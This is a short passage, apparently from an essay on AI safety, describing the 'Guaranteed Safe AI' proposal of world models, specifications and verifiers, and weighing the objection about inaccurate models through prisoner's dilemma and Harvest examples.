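In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed extending this kind of argument to advanced AI systems in general. Their approach combines a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that provides a checkable proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

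The obvious objection is that nobody can write an accurate model of people, markets and other learning systems, and that a proof based on a poor model creates false confidence. Supporters can answer that the model can leave others' choices open or include a wide range of possibilities instead of predicting what they will do, and that developers can restrict a system to settings where such a model is available.

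For multi-agent policies, how strong the objection is depends on the property. "Never defects first" and "always punishes defection" describe the agent's own moves, so a proof in the prisoner's dilemma can allow the opponent any move and needs no theory of how opponents think or learn. A guarantee about the outcome can also depend on what the other players do. If the model of Harvest lets the other four players do anything, they can strip the field, so no policy for the fifth can guarantee that the apples survive. A developer could prove survival only by assuming that the others hold back, and the critics doubt that assumption.
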